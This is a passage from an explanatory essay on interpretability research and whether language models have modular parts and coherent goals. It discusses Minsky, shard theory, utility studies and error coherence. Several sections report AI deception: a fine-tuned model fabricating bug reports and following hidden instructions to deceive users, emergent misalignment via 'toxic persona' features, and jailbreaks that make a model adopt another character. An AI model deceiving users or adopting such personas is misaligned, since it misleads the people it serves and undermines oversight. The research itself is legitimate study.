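Removing the first component eliminates *x* from the output and leaves *y* intact, even though both neurons take part in both computations. When *x* is zero, the first component can be removed without affecting the output, and the method relies on this kind of evidence. If *x* and *y* were always active together, the evidence would not favor this division over another. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks with known structure, which makes the results easy to check but doesn't show how well the method works on a language model.

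### A space that many parts share

Even a well-chosen part can be hard to describe by itself if its role depends on other parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides evidence that this is common. It borrows from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared space that many of these processes can read. In this theory, the space has limited capacity, so most processing happens outside it.

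To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, they built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It has three steps:

1. At one layer and one position in the text, measure how a slight change in the residual stream would change the last layer's residual stream, at that position and at every later one.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts.
3. Combine the average with the table the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens.

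This produces one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The J-space is the set of activity patterns formed by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity at every layer.

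The model uses these directions for more than choosing output words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

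Several processes can read the same direction. One swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their J-lens directions to begin with, especially number words.

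The J-space also seems to matter more for this kind of reasoning than the rest of the activity. Gurnee and colleagues found each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up only about 10% to 15% of the concept's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they held the relevant J-space activity at its original value, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6% of trials. So the outside part had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

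Much of what the model does doesn't depend on this space. After the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name the language as French and give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment judgments and multiple-choice answers.

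A shared space could make a network easier to describe part by part. If 100 parts write to the space and 100 others read from it, there are 10,000 possible routes between them. With a common format, a researcher could instead describe what each part writes or reads, which takes only 200 descriptions.

This works only if a part's contribution is predictable, but what enters the J-space depends on the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where it broke lines. A description of the parts that count characters would therefore have to include when their result enters the J-space, and Gurnee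 and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that controls this. The J-lens also gives only a list of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and doesn't show how the model connects them.

### Doubts about the workspace

Anthropic published three invited replies to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He expects this because a multi-step calculation has to store them somewhere, and the residual stream connects the layers. But he considers the J-lens a rough approximation, since many concepts don't correspond to a single token.

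Nanda also considered the simpler explanation that the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that swapping the country would also swap part of the answer. In some of his own prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. In Sonnet 4.5, though, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which the simpler explanation wouldn't predict.

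The most important objection here comes from Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning but think it is unclear whether these form one connected system. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, could each be widely available through separate mechanisms. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it isn't very surprising that they are influential.

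The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from removing attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. In one test, they added a concept to the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. Removing the selected heads reduced the share of concepts it reported from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the scores used to choose the heads are averages, and each head might carry only part of the J-space.

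Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, note that the brain's workspace depends on activity that feeds back on itself, which transformers largely lack. They also wanted evidence that information enters the space suddenly instead of gradually. Later analyses of ambiguous inputs, such as a mixture of two country names, provided some support for sudden entry.

Other critics reject the comparison altogether. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and the objection doesn't affect the results of the swaps. AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, which summarizes the same critic's argument, includes two narrower criticisms: an older method, the logit lens,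 already finds much of the same structure, and the researchers chose the boundaries of the "workspace" layers after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues concede both points. These criticisms weaken the claim that the J-space is a distinct region with clear edges more than the claim that many processes use the same representations.

The paper also doesn't show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. A shared space is compatible with many specialized parts, but also with overlapping circuits that use the same format.

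### Parts that compensate for one another

If descriptions of parts add up, one might expect the same of their measured effects. But removing a part can cause later parts to behave differently, as with the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a simple model to separate two reasons why removing a part might have no effect. An early part passes on the input *u*, so *x* = *u*, and a later part adds *f*:

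*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

In the first case, erasure, the later part always cancels the early one, so *f* = −*x*. In the second, self-repair, the later part adds nothing as long as *x* = *u*, but supplies *u* itself if *x* has changed. If *u* is 3, the results are:

| Case | Normal *f* | Normal *y* | *y* with *x* removed | *y* with *x* removed and *f* held at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
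| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In both cases, removing *x* alone doesn't change *y*, but removing it while holding the later part at its normal value changes *y* by 3. *The Hydra Effect* reports that these two simple circuits are surprisingly good models of what happens in real language models.

Normalization can partly compensate for the removal of a head, even without a backup part. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before converting it into scores. Suppose the stream is (8, 6) and its first number favours the right answer. The stream's length is 10, so the score is 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (5, 2) leaves (3, 4), which has a length of 5 and gives a score of 0.6. The head supplied 5 of the 8 units in favour of the answer, but removing it lowered the score by only a quarter.

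To find parts that replace each other, researchers would have to remove them together, and there are quickly too many combinations to test. A model with 1,152 attention heads has 662,976 pairs of heads and about 254 million groups of three. Holding later activity fixed takes less computation, and Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find that the activity outside the J-space had its effect through the J-space. But it puts the model in a state that might never occur naturally, so the result can be hard to interpret.

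### Locating a fact and changing it

If a model stored a fact in one part, researchers should be able to find that part and edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this by comparing the locations identified by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, with the layers where changing the weights successfully rewrote a fact. Causal tracing disturbs the part of a prompt that names the subject, then restores the original activity at one place at a time to see where the right answer returns.

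How strongly causal tracing linked a fact to a layer was essentially unrelated to how well edits to that layer worked, across several editing methods, models and datasets. Edits to layers 4 to 9 could work well even when causal tracing indicated that the fact was elsewhere.

An edit may override a fact without removing it. Suppose layer 6 adds 1 to the score for "Paris" and layer 17 adds 5. An edit that makes layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Rome" would change the answer, although most of the support for "Paris" is in layer 17. The model would still store the original fact, and a different question might bring it out. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there, and knowing where a fact is stored is not enough to choose where to edit.

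More recent evidence suggests that locating a representation can sometimes help. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when a question interrupted it during a task. They then tested it without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had fabricated. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers found 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection that had become more active in the J-space, and removed the corresponding directions. Dishonesty rose back to 0.22, while the original model stayed at 0.25. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the relevant directions raised it only to 0.23. The same kind of removal also made the original model worse. So the researchers could locate most of what training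 had changed in the first case and only some of it in the second. They were looking for a change they had just made, which is easier than finding something the model learned during pretraining.

### Fractured and entangled representations

The problem could also lie in how networks learn. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network's internal representations improve as it grows. It hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split one function into several disconnected pieces, which is called fracture, and to entangle those pieces with pieces of other functions, so that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. The network that learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, is a mild example of fracture.

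A network like this could still perform well, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that the faults are largely invisible on ordinary data. Two networks can give the same outputs on every observed input and still respond differently when someone changes them. For example, modifying the rule for addition in a network with one adder would change both sums, while modifying it in one adder of a network with two would change only one sum.

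The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from small networks that each generate a single image. Networks found by open-ended evolutionary search had a much more orderly internal structure than networks trained by gradient descent to generate the same image. This shows that good performance doesn't guarantee orderly structure, but generating one image puts little pressure on a network to learn reusable parts. Language models process the same concepts in millions of contexts, and theory suggests that pathways used by many tasks learn faster.

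The "France" experiment is close to a direct test of whether a large model has a separate piece of knowledge about France for each kind of question. One swap changed the answers about its capital, language and continent, which should not have happened if the knowledge were separate. At normal strength, though, swaps like this failed in 116 of the 192 trials. Some of those failures could be fractures, or the J-lens might have found the wrong directions for those concepts. Repeating the experiment with several methods of finding the directions would help to separate the two explanations.

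## Specialized parts, a society of mind and coherent goals

If a network contains many separate mechanisms, it might seem to have many aims, or no settled aims at all. A system without settled aims would fail differently from one that consistently pursued the wrong goal, so it matters whether the inference is sound. It has four steps:

1. The network contains specialized parts.
2. The parts have aims of their own, or at least push its behaviour in different directions.
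3. Nothing reconciles them.
4. The network therefore lacks stable goals.

A goal here is an outcome that a system keeps pursuing by adjusting what it does as circumstances change. A goal is stable if the system pursues it from one occasion to the next. Studies of clustering, circuits and routing mostly address whether specialized parts exist. The conclusion also requires that the parts conflict and that nothing settles the conflict.

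### Parts without aims

One neuron in Llama 3 8B promotes subtraction results between 150 and 180, whether the calculation is part of a tax return or a fraud. It has a function, but it doesn't work towards any outcome. A network could consist entirely of parts like this one, so finding specialized parts is not evidence that any of them have goals.

Parts of a network can push behaviour in different directions without having separate aims. In the indirect-object circuit, some attention heads raise the score of the right name and others lower it, yet the model nearly always prefers the right one. Opposing contributions are an ordinary part of calculating a single answer, like positive and negative terms in a sum.

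Ablation could in principle distinguish a part that carries an aim from one that only has a function. If a model manages an online shop, removing its neurons for addition should make it get the totals wrong but still try to sell things, while removing a part that carried the aim of selling should make it stop trying to sell but still add correctly. Most ablation studies measure only how many answers are right, so they can't tell these cases apart. In one exception, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions related to ethics from a fine-tuned Claude model, and its dishonesty returned almost to its original level.

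### Conflict in Minsky's society

Minsky gave some of his agents conflicting aims. Section 3.1 of *The Society of Mind*, "Conflict", describes a child playing with blocks, in whom an agent called Builder makes towers and another called Wrecker knocks them down. Wrecker depends on Builder for towers to smash, but they conflict when a tower is high enough for Wrecker and Builder would still make it taller. Both work under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three are under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

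Minsky supposed that a conflict tends to move upwards. If Builder and Wrecker can't resolve their conflict, Play-with-Blocks weakens and becomes less able to suppress its rivals. If the conflict continues, Play weakens too, and the child may stop playing and go to eat. He called this the principle of noncompromise. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* defines it as the principle that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors.

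Minsky's theory therefore contradicts the claim that nothing reconciles the parts, because a conflict ends when another agent takes control. The child's change of activity might look like instability, but wanting to eat and wanting to play can both be lasting features of the child. One agency can also use another to keep control. In another of Minsky's examples, a tired person keeps working by imagining that a rival is about to solve the same problem, so Work uses Anger to hold off Sleep.

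The Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces an example with more mechanical detail. Young children often say that the amount of water increases when someone pours it from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. Minsky explained how older children get this right by adding two "administrative" agents:

- **Appearance** answers "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when the agent Thin is active. When both are active, it says nothing.
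- **History** then decides, based on an agent called Confined, which registers that nobody has added or removed any water.

A transformer does not follow noncompromise by default, because its parts add their contributions to the residual stream. Suppose Tall contributes 1.2 in favour of "more" and Thin contributes 1.0 in favour of "less". The sum is 0.2 in favour of "more", which is the wrong answer. Under noncompromise, the disagreement would silence both, and History would determine the answer. A network could learn to do this, for example with a neuron that becomes active only when Tall and Thin are both active and cancels their contributions to the answer.

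Several known mechanisms do part of what noncompromise requires, including the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit and the task inputs that silence neurons in recurrent networks. But these mechanisms select a winner based on the input. Under noncompromise, a part would lose influence because the parts below it disagree, and researchers would have to look for that specifically.

The principle also depends on how long a conflict lasts. A transformer uses each layer once per token, so a conflict inside it can last only until the final layer. A longer conflict would have to continue in the text the model writes, which the model can use when producing later tokens. If a network has anything like Minsky's prolonged conflicts, they are most likely to appear in long written reasoning.

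### Shard theory

Shard theory is a more recent proposal that learning produces many separate influences on behaviour. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes the version that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed for people. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the joke-teller's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour plans that involve friends, at least in situations that bring friends to mind.

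The overview *Shard Theory* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning in general, including AI systems. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan described it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning during a lifetime. Filan also led the 2020 clustering study, but shards are quite different from the clusters in that study. A shard is defined by its effect on decisions, so its neurons don't have to be densely connected or close together.

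Pope and Turner describe the way shards combine as a kind of bidding. Take an invented person with a shard for juice and another for friendship, who is choosing between three plans:

| Plan | Bid from juice shard | Bid from friendship shard | Total | Total when nothing brings juice to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy juice alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visit a friend | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take a friend to a juice bar | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

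On a hot day, this person takes a friend to a juice bar. When nothing brings juice to mind, the same person visits the friend at home, because a different set of the same shards is active. The person settles on one plan, rather than failing to act or alternating between plans, because the shards' bids are added up.

According to shard theory, therefore, parts push behaviour in different directions but something reconciles them, so the system still has goals, though they vary with context. This makes the theory hard to test by observing choices, because someone with a single fixed ranking could make the same choices if the ranking took the weather into account, as in "juice bar on hot days, friend's house on cool ones".

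*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles established kinds of learning such as conditioning, but it doesn't address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, a person who decides to become honest might act honestly in many situations where they were never rewarded for it. If so, values would be less fragmented than a theory based on individual rewards suggests.

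Other critics have argued that most of what is right in the theory already existed under other names, or that the theory is too vague. It doesn't say how many neurons a shard has, whether neurons can move from one shard to another, or how strongly a given reward should change a bid, so it is hard to say what measurement of a language model would count against it. The modules in earlier studies don't help with this, because nearly all of them are specialized for abilities or topics, while a shard is specialized for an outcome.

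### Preferences that fit one ranking

Researchers can also measure whether a model's choices are coherent without examining its parts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, the researchers used a procedure to select the most informative ones. They asked about each of these several times and in both orders.

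They then tried to explain all of a model's answers with one utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model favours it. Because answers vary, each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.2 and each has a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

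The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce circular preferences in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

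They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The results are good evidence that large models' answers to this kind of question are not random or unconnected. There are several reasons to doubt that they reveal goals:

- **Forced choice.** A model that regards two outcomes as equal, or that would refuse to choose, still has to answer A or B. Some of the apparent preferences could come from the format.
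- **Averaging over order.** A model that always answers "A" chooses *x* in one order and *y* in the other, so its average is 50%, which looks like indifference. If larger models depend less on order, they will seem more decisive even if their preferences haven't changed.
- **Knowledge.** A model could give consistent answers because it knows how people usually rate such outcomes. Its ranking of cities by population would also contain few circles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another more closely, and they suggest that shared training text is the cause.
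- **Words without consequences.** Most of the experiments asked models to state a preference. None of them tested whether a model acting over many steps would work towards the outcomes it ranked highly.

The study's results also include some inconsistency, because GPT-4o's answers fit together within one question format but can conflict between two. Its utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but if asked directly, it may deny that it values one country's people more than another's.

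Time is another possible source of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum *A* after *t* months is worth

*A* / (1 + *kt*)

This fit improved with model size. Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. If *k* is 0.2, then $1,500 in six months is worth $682, so $1,000 now is better. But if both payments are a year further away, the $1,500 is worth $326 and the $1,000 only $294, so it's better to wait. A system with this curve would plan to wait, then choose the $1,000 once it became available. An exponential curve never causes such reversals, because the same delay always reduces value by the same proportion. The researchers always compared a later sum with one available immediately, so they didn't test whether any model reverses its choice.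 They also left out models whose answers did not produce consistent curves.

### Systematic and erratic errors

Coherent answers about hypothetical events might not lead to coherent behaviour on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

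error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if all errors are systematic and 1 if all are erratic.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests a model's program passed. Suppose that a program passes one test in a share *p* of attempts. The error is then 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is

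*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

so for a single test it is simply the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate with more weight on the tests that fail more often. It therefore measures how likely a failed test is to succeed if the model tries again. A model that fails a test in all 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that fails in only three has 0.9. This means that a more capable model can look less coherent on such tasks just because it fails less often.

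Hägele and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on this effect. For each task, they compared attempts in which a model took more actions than its median with attempts in which it took fewer. The scores were similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more erratic. They found the same for longer reasoning on difficult science questions. Errors also became more erratic on tasks that generally needed more reasoning, both in the frontier models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and in the open Qwen3 family.

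The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as erratic, though this trend was noisy. The largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from *E* attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias didn't change. For example, if the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging eight attempts reduces the variance to about 0.04 and error-incoherence to about 0.27. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

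The abstract concludes that advanced AI is "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". This goes further than the measurements, because neither bias nor variance measures goals directly. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, but probably because of a mistaken belief. A model that makes a different mistake each time may still be trying to answer correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that training did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing on the tasks they chose, and that systematic errors could dominate if it did. They also did not investigate what inside the models causes the variance, so their result is not evidence that competing modules cause it.

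The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers and asked for a single letter each time. This removes much of the variation between attempts, which is what Hägele and colleagues measured. A model could rank outcomes consistently on average and still act erratically over a long task.

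### Characters that a model can switch between

Small changes to a model can sometimes alter its apparent aims across many subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It would be unexpected if each domain had its own aims, because training on code would then probably change only the aims involved in writing code.

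*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. Increasing feature number 10 was more effective at making the original model misaligned than increasing any other feature. The pretraining documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. The jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) that activated it most told the model to adopt a different character. The paper therefore interprets the feature as a "toxic persona", a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

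*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Changing a single feature could make aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and could bring the rate in misaligned models back almost to the baseline. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

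The 62% figure is the highest rate they obtained, and adding artificial activity can push a model into states it wouldn't reach by itself. But the evidence from fine-tuning agrees with the evidence from steering, so a few features probably do control much of the change.

This is better evidence than any study of abilities that something inside a network can push its behaviour towards different ends. Either character can use the model's knowledge and grammar, as one would expect if aims and abilities are partly separate. However, the persona features don't fit the idea of many parts with conflicting aims very well. When the toxic persona is strong, behaviour changes in the same direction across unrelated subjects, which is a kind of coherence. The model is unstable in that it moves easily from one character to another.

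Personas fit shard theory only in part. A persona influences decisions in some contexts more than others, as shard theory predicts. But according to Vetter and colleagues, personas come from pretraining text, while shard theory attributes values to the history of rewards. Reinforcement learning may often select among characters the model already learned from stories, instead of building up the model's values one reward at a time.

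### Debates within written reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, often questioning and correcting themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these models reason better because they simulate a debate between several voices. The paper mentions Minsky as one forerunner of the idea.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and a set of ordinary models worked on 8,262 problems in science, mathematics, logic and other subjects. A language model acting as judge then counted conversational behaviours in the reasoning. After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. In one chemistry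 problem, the judge identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that checked assumptions.

The definitions make this result less striking. A "conflict of perspectives" includes remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", which a person working alone might also write. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But those transcripts had several speakers, so giving the judge the notes of one person thinking aloud would better test whether it finds voices that aren't there. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

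They also have causal evidence that the conversational style affects performance. In a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" in conversations. They gave the model 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

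The gain may come more from checking than from conversation. Strengthening the feature for surprise also made the model verify its results more often, and these puzzles reward trial and error. Randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than non-conversational ones, so most of the gain was specific to the surprise feature. However, the researchers' statistical model attributes only about a fifth of the gain to verification and similar strategies, and that estimate depends on the judge having counted every instance of them.

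Kim and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of puzzle. The reward was 90% for accuracy and 10% for correct format, with nothing for conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps, and questions and disagreements became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. The model rarely reconciled the different approaches, which suggests that they competed instead of combining.

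This pattern is somewhat like noncompromise, since when one line of reasoning runs into trouble, another takes over. A direct test would measure whether the model becomes more likely to abandon an approach the longer the disagreement about it lasts, but Kim and colleagues didn't run one.

Even if the voices are a useful description, they are not the specialized parts found in the earlier studies. One set of weights writes all of them, and a network with no internal modules could learn to write a dialogue. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers through two pathways but describes using a single schoolbook method. More importantly for the argument about goals, the simulated voices disagree about how to solve the problem, but all of them are trying to find the right answer.

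### Modularity and stability can come apart

A system can be highly modular and have one stable goal. Minsky's Builder, which makes towers of blocks, is an example when nothing interferes with it. Builder can't make a tower alone, so it calls on other agents, including Add (*1.4 The World of Blocks*). Add in turn calls on Find, Put and Get, which depend on agents such as Move and Grasp (*3.3 Hierarchies*). Of all these agents, only Builder has anything to do with towers as such. Similarly, a traditional chess program has separate parts for listing legal moves, looking ahead and judging positions, and it tries to win every game.

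At the other extreme, a system with no parts at all can behave erratically. Take a rule that turns a number between 0 and 1 into another one:

next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

This rule can't be divided into modules and has no conflicting aims. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.54, then 0.99. Starting from 0.3001, the first few numbers are almost the same, but after 14 steps one sequence has reached about 0.05 and the other about 1.00. Small differences grow because each result becomes the next input, just as a language model's output becomes part of its next input.

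Hägele and colleagues observed a milder version of this in transformers of different sizes, which they trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The training data contained only one objective, so the networks had no competing aims to learn. Their errors still became more erratic with each step, and increasing the size of the network reduced the systematic error faster than the erratic error. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.
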